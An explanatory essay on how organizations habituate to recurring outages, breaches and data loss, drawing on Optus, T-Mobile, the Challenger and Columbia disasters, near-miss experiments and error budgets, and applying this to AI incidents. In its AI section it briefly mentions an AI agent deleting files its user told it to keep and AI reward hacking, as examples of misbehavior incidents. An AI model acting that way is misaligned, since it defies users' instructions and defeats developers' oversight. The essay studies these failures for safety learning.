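# How organizations get used to recurring data loss, outages and breaches, and what that means for AI incidents

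## What counts as a chronic non-fatal failure

A chronic non-fatal failure is one that keeps recurring and that the organization survives each time, however much it harms others. Lost data, service outages and security breaches are the usual examples. An organization can have the same kind of failure year after year, apologize each time, pay a fine or compensation, and change little. This is puzzling because every episode is embarrassing, some are very expensive, and managers tend to promise that it will not happen again.

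Optus, an Australian phone company, had two such failures in two years. On 8 November 2023 its network failed, for some customers for as long as 12 hours. Davis (2024) reports in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* that the outage affected around 10 million customers and that around 2,700 emergency calls did not get through, up from a first count of 228. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the chief executive, said she could "confidently assure the Australian public" that "this specific issue" would not cause another outage of that nature (Parliament of Australia, *Optus' response to the network outage*). Optus companies paid more than A$12 million in penalties.

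On 18 September 2025, an Optus network upgrade went wrong, and 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect over about 14 hours. James, in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*, reports two deaths linked to the outage and an apology from the chairman. The communications regulator, ACMA, opened an investigation and noted at the time that it had found Optus in breach of the same rules in 2023. It sued in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches and giving the "recurrence" of a major outage so soon after the last one as one reason (ACMA, 2026). At up to A$250,000 a breach, the penalty could in theory reach about A$251 million.

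Strictly speaking, Bayer Rosmarin's promise may have held, because the 2025 outage began with a different error. Nobody diverted voice calls before closing a gateway at an exchange in South Australia. Even if Optus had fully repaired the 2023 fault, the same kind of failure happened again.

T-Mobile, the third-largest wireless carrier in the United States, also had breaches in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 2021 breach affected 76.6 million people, and T-Mobile paid $350 million to settle class actions over it. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the company later settled an investigation by the US Federal Communications Commission for $31.5 million, half as a penalty and half as a commitment to spend on its own security. Although two more breaches had followed the first, T-Mobile described them all in a statement to GeekWire as "incidents that occurred years ago and were immediately addressed".

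### Data loss, outages and breaches

Data loss is the destruction or corruption of information that an organization meant to keep. An outage is a period when a service is unavailable to its users. A breach exposes information, or the systems that hold it, to someone with no right to access them.

Data loss is much less common than outages. In 2023, hardware or software failures made services unavailable at 18.0% of European Union enterprises with ten or more staff and destroyed or corrupted data at 3.9%, according to the official statistics in EU Reporter's *Awareness of ICT security issues rising in enterprises*.

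The longest-running evidence on outages comes from the Uptime Institute, which studies the reliability of data centers. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that 47% of operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. This large improvement counts against any general claim that organizations never learn from recurring failures. But 89% of the operators who had suffered an outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, up from 80% in 2024.

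In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same share as a year earlier. But that figure includes attempts, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to trick staff. Only 19% of all businesses were victims of a cyber crime. Those victims had a median of three crimes in the year and a mean of 19, so a minority of businesses must have been hit many times. These counts per victim are the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring chronic failure, because the headline percentages don't show whether the same organizations had trouble in the previous period.

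All such numbers also depend on somebody noticing the incidents. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) shows that 42% of Finnish businesses reported security incidents, compared with 12% of Slovak ones. These incidents include unavailable services, destroyed data and disclosed data. The true gap is probably smaller, because Finnish businesses may detect and report more of their incidents.

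"Non-fatal" here means that the organization survives. The failure can still harm other people, as it did the Optus callers. Economists call the costs an organization imposes on outsiders externalities, and the usual measures of failure tend to leave them out. The median cost that British businesses report for their most disruptive breach or attack is £0, but that is only what the business thinks the incident cost it, and does not include harm to a customer whose details leaked. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) grades outages on a five-step scale from "negligible" to "severe". This scale takes some account of outsiders, since its top two grades mention possible safety problems, but most of its criteria are the operator's own losses: money, customers, reputation and trouble with regulators.

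### Habituation, normalization and deliberate tolerance

Someone watching from outside sees the failure recur and sees little change. At least three different things could be going on inside.

Habituation here means a weakening response to a repeated event without a matching fall in the danger. The term comes from research on behavior. *Habituation to pain* uses the standard scientific definition, from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues, which is a decline in response "that results from repeated stimulation" and is not explained by tired senses or muscles. A similar distinction is useful for organizations, because a security team that receives more alerts than it has time to read is short of staff rather than habituated, and needs a different remedy. The scientific definition does not include danger, and habituation is often good for an animal, because most repeated noises are harmless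 and ignoring them saves effort. It becomes a problem when the event remains dangerous.

*Learning in Plants* lists other laboratory findings about habituation. It sets in faster when the stimulus is weak or repeated rapidly, and it spreads to similar stimuli. The response returns after a long pause or a strong new stimulus. Applying this to companies is only an analogy, but if it holds even roughly, an organization will stop reacting to small, frequent failures first.

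In her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a departure from an organization's own standard becomes its accepted practice. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes how this usually happens in healthcare. Staff report near misses, thin staffing, failing equipment or skipped safety steps, but nothing terrible follows, so the practice continues and eventually becomes routine. *Adverse Moral Selection* adds, citing Banja's work on hospitals, that serious departures can last for years, usually under pressure to perform and rarely out of malice, until the people involved no longer see them as wrong.

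Normalization of deviance differs from habituation because it changes the standard itself. An engineer who is used to an alarm and ignores it is breaking a rule that still stands, and would probably admit it. Once the deviance is normal, the working rule is that the alarm can wait, so an engineer who lets it wait is doing the job correctly by that rule.

Deliberate tolerance means that someone weighed the harm from a failure against the expense of preventing it and accepted the failure. Data center operators do this when they decide how much backup power to buy. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% most commonly install a complete duplicate set of power equipment, while 40% most commonly install one unit more than the load requires. High prices and lack of space may be pushing newer sites towards the cheaper arrangement. The builders of some large AI training sites went further,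 putting them up quickly with relatively little protection against failure. This can be reasonable because a training run already stops and restarts when components break, so an interruption wastes work but doesn't cut off any customers. Software companies formalize the same trade-off in an error budget, the amount of downtime or error that a service's operators decide in advance to tolerate over a period.

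Tolerance of this kind can be sensible. It can also rest on a bad estimate, or on one that was right five years ago but that nobody has checked since, in which case it begins to resemble normalization. The people who accept the risk also may not bear it themselves.

Records, preferably from before the failure, can show which of these is at work in a given case. If the tolerance was deliberate, there should be an estimate of the loss, a limit, the name of whoever accepted it, and evidence of some action when losses passed the limit. A justification that first appears after the outage is weak evidence of deliberate tolerance. To identify normalization, one can compare successive versions of the standard, including the unwritten version that new staff learn, and look for waivers that became permanent or alarms that managers reclassified as routine. With habituation, the standard stays the same,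 but escalation gets slower, investigations get shorter and spending per incident falls, while the incidents stay as frequent and as bad as before.

The laboratory findings suggest another way to distinguish habituation from normalization. A strong, unfamiliar event should temporarily revive a habituated response even if no rules change, whereas a normalized practice should persist until someone rewrites the standard. This test works better with medium-sized shocks, because a big enough disaster tends to prompt both a renewed response and a change of rules.

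In the British survey, 61% of businesses took some action after a breach or attack to prevent another. Doing nothing may have been a reasonable decision for the other four in ten, because the typical breach or attack cost nothing. But the survey does not record whether those businesses decided not to act or just let the matter drop, so it can't show whether they were complacent.

The Optus emergency-call failure is hard to classify, even with an independent review. According to James, a call center did not escalate the concerns of five people who said their emergency calls were not working, and the network operations center attributed early alerts to the upgrade then under way. Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem, but once Optus knew of it, the repair took minutes. Kerry Schott, who led the review, blamed a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure,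 which suggests that the standard was still in place and that nobody had knowingly accepted the risk. It would clearly be habituation if staff had seen alerts at every upgrade and stopped investigating them, and normalization if the center had a settled understanding that upgrade alerts do not count. Deciding between the two would require knowing how staff had handled the alerts from earlier upgrades. Disorganization could also explain the 13-hour delay, even if nobody had got used to anything. The review criticized the company for working in silos, and Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* describes a workplace culture that slowed its response to crises.

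### Absorption, near misses and AI incidents

Absorption is the handling of an incident through existing routines, such as a patch, a payout, a fine or a notice, without changing what produced it. The term applies whatever the organization's reason, so a company may absorb a breach because it is used to breaches, because its standards have drifted, or because it has calculated that prevention would cost more. T-Mobile's $350 million payout looks like absorption. Its settlement with the FCC is less clear, because half the money was for security work and the agency expected the company to address "foundational security flaws". If that work succeeded, it changed some of the conditions that produced the breaches.

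A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster and did not, partly by chance. Donnellan and colleagues mention several involving very large data centers and regional power grids, any of which could have caused a major grid outage. A precursor is a small failure that shares a cause or a step with a larger possible failure. An event can be both, but identifying a near miss means judging how close the disaster came, while identifying a precursor means finding what the small event and the large one have in common. For example, when a phone's own network is down, an emergency call is supposed to pass to a rival network. In the 2023 Optus outage a technical fault prevented this, and in the 2025 outage only 66 callers managed it. If a test call had failed to switch networks before these outages, it would have hurt nobody and would have been a precursor of both.

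The vocabulary for AI is less settled. Here, an AI misbehavior incident is an event in which an AI system acts against the instructions or limits set for it, with real effects or a real chance of them. An AI agent that deletes files its user told it to leave alone would qualify. So would some cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, if the consequences could reach beyond a sealed test. A person who makes fake pornography with an image generator that follows instructions has caused harm with AI, but the system did not misbehave in this sense.

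The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalog, has collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses since November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) sorts such incidents by how the harm came about, and separates deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems from "AI failures", which are errors, malfunctions and bias. Misbehavior would mostly fall among the failures, but many failures are not misbehavior. For example, a face-recognition system that identifies the wrong person has made an error without disobeying anyone. The database also relies on journalism, as Hoffmann points out, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention. For these reasons, there is no figure for AI misbehavior comparable to those for outages and breaches.

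Companies could supply one, but they have reasons not to. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that opposing lawyers would ask for any written record of AI harms in a lawsuit. McGregor founded the database because companies had no shared record of their mistakes and were repeating one another's. Eight years later, the sharing he hoped for has not happened. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would at least define the terms.

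A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a much greater danger. Whether an incident counts as one depends partly on who is judging it. The company involved may treat an incident as routine while outside researchers looking at the same log files regard it as a warning shot.

One question about AI is whether developers, and the investors, customers, insurers and regulators around them, are getting used to AI misbehavior as they got used to outages and breaches. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the conditions for drift already exist at the companies building the most capable models: intense commercial and national competition, reassurance from past success, secrecy, and weak outside oversight. These conditions don't prove that drift is happening, and proof will be hard to get. The companies have a stake in the safety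 standards they write, and a standard that has slipped can look much the same on paper as one revised for good reasons. The best-documented test is the 2026 incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Organizations that get used to small AI failures may also miss a warning, if those failures share a cause or step with a catastrophe. In that case, a company that patches each incident and moves on is discarding information it may not get again from an incident this small. If there is no such link, getting used to the failures is still careless, and unfair to whoever was hurt, but it conceals nothing about the larger danger.

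## How a recurring fault becomes normal inside an organization

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed, letting hot gas escape. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that flights were damaging these seals.

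Vaughan went to the original records in the US National Archives to find out why NASA kept flying the shuttle. She published a book on the subject in 1996 and summarized its argument for wildland firefighters in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997).

### From damage to acceptable risk

The engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's boosters went through the same steps each time a booster returned with a damaged O-ring. The damage was a sign of danger because the design predicted none. They officially acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. If it came back safely, they could count that flight as a reason for confidence at the next review.

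In Vaughan's view, the first decision to accept O-ring damage was the most important because it set a precedent. One manager told her that there was no going back after it. The group accepted the damage because each joint had a second O-ring, which their analysis showed would hold if the first one failed. According to Retro Report's documentary *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its own O-ring requirements so that a shuttle could fly with minimal erosion (hot gas eating away the rubber), rather than stop the program to redesign the joint. Over the following flights, the group accepted more and more damage.

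At least seven of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster had heat damage to O-rings in the type of joint that later failed, and others had damage in a different joint near the nozzle. Vaughan writes that erosion occurred on every flight from mid-1985 on.

The engineers saw the evidence of O-ring damage gradually, so the reason to stop was less obvious to them than it seems in hindsight. Early on, flights with damage alternated with flights without it. Even a piece of lint on an O-ring could cause damage. The engineers would find and correct a cause like this, and several flights without trouble would then seem to confirm that they had solved the problem.

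In January 1985, a shuttle launch after three nights at about 20°F (−7°C) produced the worst O-ring damage so far. Some people suspected the cold. But many other things had also damaged O-rings, nobody had evidence that the cold had caused this damage, and another such cold spell in Florida seemed unlikely. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

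By the middle of that year the damage had become routine. NASA had introduced a procedure to make sure the O-rings sat in the right position, which also made erosion more likely. When the erosion appeared as predicted, the engineers took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

Recurring faults also seemed normal because everyone at NASA expected problems. The shuttle was a new design, and because it was reusable, it came back from each flight with damage that staff had to analyze and repair. "The Acceptable Risk Process", a 1981 NASA document, stated that some risk would remain after the agency had done everything it could, and that staff had to judge before each flight whether that risk was acceptable. To NASA engineers, the phrase "acceptable erosion" in a report was ordinary language.

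NASA had a written procedure, a formal decision and people responsible for it, as in deliberate tolerance, but it had no limit that held. When the damage went beyond what the group had accepted before, they extended the limit to include it. According to Vaughan, each decision looked small and correct to the people making it, and they did not notice that all the decisions went in the same direction.

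### A mistake or a gamble

A presidential commission's report on the disaster and the press coverage left the public with a simpler explanation. In this version, managers knew the launch was dangerous, but overruled their engineers and broke safety rules because they were under pressure to keep to the schedule. The magazine Astronomy describes groupthink, in which the members of a close group suppress their doubts, as another theory that was dominant until 1996.

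Vaughan had begun with some of the same assumptions and dropped them as she read the records. The Thiokol engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had assessed the O-rings in earlier years and repeatedly recommended flying. The NASA managers who challenged them had stopped launches before. NASA never allowed outside contact with a crew in the first 48 hours of a flight, which contradicted a rumor that it needed to launch in time for President Reagan to talk to the crew during a speech to Congress. Vaughan found that managers had followed all of NASA's rules for launch decisions, both from 1977 to 1985 and on the night before the launch. She concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct.

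Her weakest argument is that managers who believed the morning was unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F (4 to 10°C). The engineers wanted at least 53°F (12°C), so waiting until then would not have met their objection. The argument still has some force, because a manager who knew he was gambling would probably have waited a few hours for better odds.

NASA's procedures included a way to waive a requirement, so the group could fly with a fault that violated the design and still follow every rule. Vaughan thinks this made matters worse, because people who had followed all the procedures believed they had done everything possible for safety.

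The engineers also could not get readings from the O-rings during a flight, Vaughan explained in an interview for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025). They had to wait for the hardware to return before they could work out what had gone wrong and fix it, so everything they learned about damaged O-rings in flight came from flights that had returned safely.

The evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold forecast in a two-hour teleconference. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, which also had the worst damage. They had prepared their charts in a rush, and the charts were inconsistent. The data included problems on the warmest launch, at 75°F (24°C), and results indicating that the O-rings would hold at 30°F (−1°C). All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis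 was flawed and unlikely to convince the managers.

Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama attacked the Thiokol engineers' argument against launching, as was normal in a flight review. Thiokol's staff then went off the line to confer, and four of the company's managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. When Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke, so people at the other sites did not learn that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that the top decision maker at Marshall had started a list of people to call to stop the launch.

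Under the original design, any damage would have been a reason not to fly. After years of accepted damage, the engineers had to prove that this flight was different, and they did not have the numbers to do so. NASA demanded quantitative evidence for a recommendation to wait as well as for one to launch. Vaughan suggests concern and hunches should have been enough to wait, though she admits this is easier to see in retrospect.

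### Why nobody stopped the drift

NASA's several layers of review and its safety organization let the flights continue. NASA later made the same kind of error with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. "We were comfortable with it," the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, said a few days after the loss, as he held up a similar piece of foam and doubted that foam had caused the loss.

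Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, compares the two disasters in *System Effects*. She argues that concealment can't explain them, because everyone at NASA knew about both problems. But the people in charge of oversight couldn't see how serious the problems were. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure and its members' dependence on one another for information hide the seriousness of a problem from those overseeing it.

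NASA's Flight Readiness Review was an open, adversarial process with four levels, meant to challenge every engineering judgment before a launch. But the senior officials and outside specialists at the upper levels relied on the project group for information about the O-rings. When the group judged the O-ring damage safe, the next level based its own judgment on the group's evidence and conclusions. The four levels therefore gave much less protection than four independent checks would have.

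NASA's safety staff had similar difficulties. They depended on the agency for money and authority, lost people to budget cuts and could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was more independent but visited infrequently. Problems reached the safety staff only if NASA's engineers had defined them as serious.

The sociologist Barry Turner had already found a similar pattern in many kinds of disaster. In *Man-made Disasters* (1978), he described a long incubation period before the event, during which people ignore or misread warnings. Structural secrecy is one reason warnings can accumulate. Each group sees its own part of the problem, judges it tolerable and passes on that judgment without most of the doubts. Vaughan sees hope in the long incubation period because it gives people more chances to intervene.

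Turner's account leaves open why the drift tends to go towards danger. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an answer in the 1990s. He pictured an organization as working inside three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can manage; and if it crosses the third, it has an accident. Managers keep pushing to cut costs, and staff keep looking for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the organization away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People feel high costs and heavy workloads every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it.

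NASA was under both kinds of pressure. It had won support for the shuttle by telling Congress that the program would largely pay for itself, which required frequent flights. Engineers and managers worked evenings and weekends to finish the paperwork for each launch. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", and from then on, according to Vaughan, developmental testing was impossible. NASA still stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it would not delay them to fully investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

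Some of this also applies to outages and data loss. Optus's network operations center attributed early alerts to the upgrade then under way. Its staff, like NASA's engineers, were working in a setting where some trouble was normal. But an outage hurts customers every time, whereas O-ring damage hurt nobody until it killed seven people. A phone company therefore gets clearer evidence of danger than NASA did, and has more reason to act on it, unless most of the harm falls on outsiders and never appears in the company's own accounts.

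### Experiments on near misses

Vaughan's evidence comes from one agency, so it can't show whether people in general become more confident after a lucky escape. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision making at Georgetown University, tested this in experiments.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in charge of a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and avoided failure only by chance in a third. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and significantly worse after the failure.

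In a second set of studies, students made the risky decision themselves while operating a simulated Mars rover, and their pay depended on the results. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on how likely the rover's wheels were to fail, but only the near-miss group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. In one version, about three-quarters of participants who knew the rover had come through earlier sandstorms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others, according to the researchers' later article in Harvard Business Review.

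It might be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out in *Interpreting Near Misses* that safety professionals usually know roughly how many near misses there are for every accident, so to them more near misses mean a higher chance of an accident. Most other people don't know this ratio. If a tank has almost exploded hundreds of times but never has, they can sensibly conclude that the safeguards work.

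The strength of this argument depends on the number of escapes. If every shuttle launch had the same independent chance, *p*, of ending in disaster, the probability of 24 safe launches in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁴. That is 79% if *p* is 1%, and still 29% if *p* is 5%. A record of 24 safe flights is therefore compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept. Hundreds of safe flights would be much better evidence if conditions stayed the same, but conditions were different on the morning of Challenger's launch.

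Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were reasoning in this way and concluded that they also felt less at risk even when their estimate of the probability of failure stayed roughly the same. This would be a problem for any organization that relies on written risk assessments, because the people who use an assessment could become more willing to take risks while the number in it stays the same.

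Later studies found a similar effect with more ordinary hazards. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes an experiment that Dillon and Tinsley ran with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University. About 100 participants, some of them MBA students, imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group learned nothing about past near misses, another learned of one in the previous year, and the third learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer protective measures after a near miss.

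The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, with participants whose real expertise in such hazards varied. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions.

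Most near misses can be described as either a success or a failure. An engineer who finds one damaged O-ring and one intact O-ring can report that the backup worked or that the first seal failed. NASA's group emphasized that the backup worked, and the experiments suggest that this description would have made later flights feel safer.

It is less clear how much careful wording helps. Sandman reads the research as showing that describing a near miss in a way that stresses vulnerability only cancels the false reassurance, so that people who hear it take about as many precautions as people who know of no near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a result that fits his reading. People who knew of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than either people with no information or people who knew of a near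 miss with noticeable bad consequences. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their underlying taste for risk. So a manager who reports a near miss carefully may prevent complacency without making anyone more cautious than before.

Most of these experiments come from the same small group of researchers. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) is an exception, and reports four studies of risky choices after near misses. Kirshner attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such events happen overall. This mechanism is different from a general feeling of safety, and it suggests a different remedy, which is to show people the overall failure rate when they decide.

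Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed the state and hit North Carolina. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year but did not find one. Their study shows that people who escape one danger don't always become less cautious about the next. It doesn't refute the experiments, because residents could have seen Bertha as either a false alarm or a close call.

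Individuals' answers to a questionnaire also may not show how an organization would behave, because its records, reviews and safety department are supposed to correct individual errors. At NASA, these mostly passed the group's judgment upwards. Airlines appear to do better with some near misses, and Georgetown University describes research suggesting that they learn from those in categories already known to cause accidents. Tinsley has since argued that bad leadership is only sometimes to blame when organizations fail to learn from near misses, because basic psychology also makes learning from them harder.

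### Learning and forgetting

NASA reacted strongly to the loss of Challenger. It moved the managers responsible to other jobs or let them retire early. It reviewed its whole list of critical components, began to track anomalies over time and let engineers take part in every level of the flight review. Its leaders promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia for many of the same organizational reasons.

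One of Vaughan's explanations is that some of the reforms never really happened. The commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over all safety staff, but NASA let each of its centers keep its own safety organization, reporting to the head of that center. The money for these organizations came from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA carried out other reforms but later undid them. Vaughan says budget decisions by Congress and the White House also undermined the changes, so it is impossible to know how far the usual explanation, that attention fades and old habits return, was true at NASA.

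In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, the management researchers Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) looked for the same cycle in a whole industry. They developed a theory from the two shuttle disasters and tested it on all the drug companies that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of these 146 companies had a serious error in that period. A serious error could be the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning on a label.

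After a serious error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers interpreted this as a shift in attention from innovation to safety. Over time the effect weakened and other priorities returned, which led to later errors. The reasons for forgetting included staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, investor pressure and long periods without problems. Polidoro said no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at two competing goals.

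Patent applications and clinical trials show what a company is doing, but they are only indirect evidence of how safe its drugs are. A regulator may demand more trials after a boxed warning whether or not the company has become more careful. The later decline could also be reasonable if the company found and fixed the problem. The best evidence against this explanation is that the decline led to more errors.

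The pattern looks more like habituation than normalization of deviance, because caution revived after a shock and then faded. NASA seems to have gone through both. Its attention to safety rose and fell, while its engineers came to accept foam strikes, which the design did not allow for, as they had accepted damaged O-rings. To avoid repeated failures, a company may therefore need both to stay attentive after the memory of the last failure has faded and to check what its staff now consider normal.

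Haunschild and her colleagues studied errors serious enough to disrupt a company. If small, chronic, non-fatal failures produce a weaker reaction, a company may return to its old priorities sooner, or never leave them. The study did not compare serious errors with minor ones, so its results do not show whether this happens.

### The problem of selected cases

Researchers chose to study Challenger, Columbia and Turner's cases because they had ended in disaster, which weakens them as evidence. The Harvard Business Review article discussed in Mistake Bank (2011) reported that near misses had preceded every disaster and business crisis it examined, but this does not show how often near misses lead to disaster.

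Suppose 10 of 1,000 factories have a serious explosion, and all 10 had near misses beforehand. If only 20 of the other factories had near misses too, a factory with near misses has a one in three chance of an explosion. If 900 of the others had them, the chance is about one in 91. An investigator who visits only the 10 factories that exploded will find near misses at all of them in both cases, and so can't tell which chance is correct.

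Sandman argues from experience that when experts look for earlier near misses after an accident, they almost always find some, but nobody catalogs the near misses that weren't followed by an accident. He asks whether a tank that blew up had more near misses than the tanks that didn't. Without an answer, it is hard to say that anyone should have worried about that tank in particular.

Vaughan's own account suggests that organizations often come to accept faults that never cause harm. Unexpected faults appeared on many parts of the shuttle on every mission, and NASA judged them acceptable and flew again. Two of them, O-ring damage and foam loss, each destroyed a shuttle. A list of all the accepted faults and their outcomes would show how often NASA's judgment turned out to be correct, and whether the O-ring and foam problems had looked any different beforehand. If they had not, it would be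 much harder to blame the engineers for accepting them or to tell others how to choose better.

The objection is weaker against some of the evidence than the rest. Dillon and Tinsley ran experiments in which they assigned the near miss themselves, so their results do not depend on picking out disasters. The results show that a near miss can make people take more risk, but not how often this ends badly outside the laboratory. Haunschild and her colleagues included the 98 drug companies that had no serious error, so their study is the better test of a whole industry, although it covers only eight years. Vaughan's work is strongest as a detailed account of how competent people who follow the rules can come to accept a dangerous fault. It can't establish the odds of disaster for an organization that has not had one, including the AI laboratories to which a 2026 paper applies her theory.

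Vaughan's 1997 writing partly answers the charge of hindsight. Six years before the Columbia disaster, she wrote that the reforms after Challenger had left many of the organizational causes untouched, and that another failure was a logical possibility. She was right, but NASA flew 87 missions safely between the two disasters, and someone who judged the reforms after any one of them would have seen another success. With a constant 1% risk per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle is 21% over 24 flights and 63% over 100. A fault that is harmless on nearly every flight can therefore still be likely to destroy a shuttle if an agency keeps accepting it for long enough.

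## Outages and data loss as budgeted costs

NASA kept raising the amount of O-ring damage it would accept. Many software companies try to prevent this kind of drift by deciding in advance how much a service may fail and what they will do if it fails more than that.

One argument for tolerating some failure is that each further cut in downtime costs much more than the last and does less for users. Someone whose home internet fails for an hour a month will hardly notice whether an email service is down for four minutes or 26 seconds. The engineers who would spend a year on that improvement could instead build something customers want or fix security holes. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the group that keeps Google's services running, concluded that "100% is the wrong reliability target for pretty much everything", as a speaker recounts in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level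 Objectives (Google)*.

A service that almost never fails can also be a hazard, because people start to assume it never will and build systems that depend on it. This happened at Google with Chubby, an internal system that many of its other services use. Google's engineers began taking Chubby offline on purpose in any quarter when it had not failed enough on its own, so that other teams would find out what broke without it.

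### How an error budget works

An error budget is the amount of failure that a reliability target allows. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime and a target of 99.99% allows 4.32. GitLab, which hosts software projects, uses a 28-day period in its *Engineering Error Budgets*, so a target of 99.95% allows 20.16 minutes.

Developers can release new features as they like while some of the budget remains. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks must halt all changes and releases, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. Google has found that about 70% of its outages follow changes to a running system, so a freeze removes the most common cause. The freeze also gives developers, who normally want to release more, a reason to care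 about reliability. The policy has a separate rule for recurring faults. If one class of outage uses more than a fifth of a quarter's budget, fixing it becomes a top priority for the next quarter.

An error budget deliberately tolerates failure up to a written limit and sets a penalty for exceeding it. NASA had no such arrangement. The arrangement depends on people keeping to it. Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires everyone with a stake in the service to approve the target, the engineers to agree that they can meet it in normal conditions, and the organization to commit to using the budget when it sets priorities.

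### How much prevention is worth buying

Error budgets limit downtime but don't determine how much a company should spend to prevent a loss. The best-known answer, for security breaches, comes from two professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company that faces a probability *v* of a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and a loss *L* if the breach happens. Its expected loss is *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the company should choose the *z* that maximizes

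(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

This is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent on security. The best *z* is the level of spending at which one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* restates the result that, for two broad families of the function *S*, the best *z* is never more than *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. It should spend at most about $368,000 on preventing the breach, and often less. For example, if spending *z* dollars divides the probability of a breach by 1 + *z*/250,000, the best amount is $250,000. That halves the probability to 5% and the expected loss to $500,000. Spending another $250,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $167,000. Counting only its own costs, the company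 is therefore right to accept a 5% chance of losing $10 million.

But *L* includes only the company's own loss. If the same breach would also cost customers $30 million, the best amount to spend for the company and its customers combined is $750,000, which would reduce the probability of a breach to 2.5%. A company that doesn't have to pay for its customers' losses has no financial reason to spend the other $500,000.

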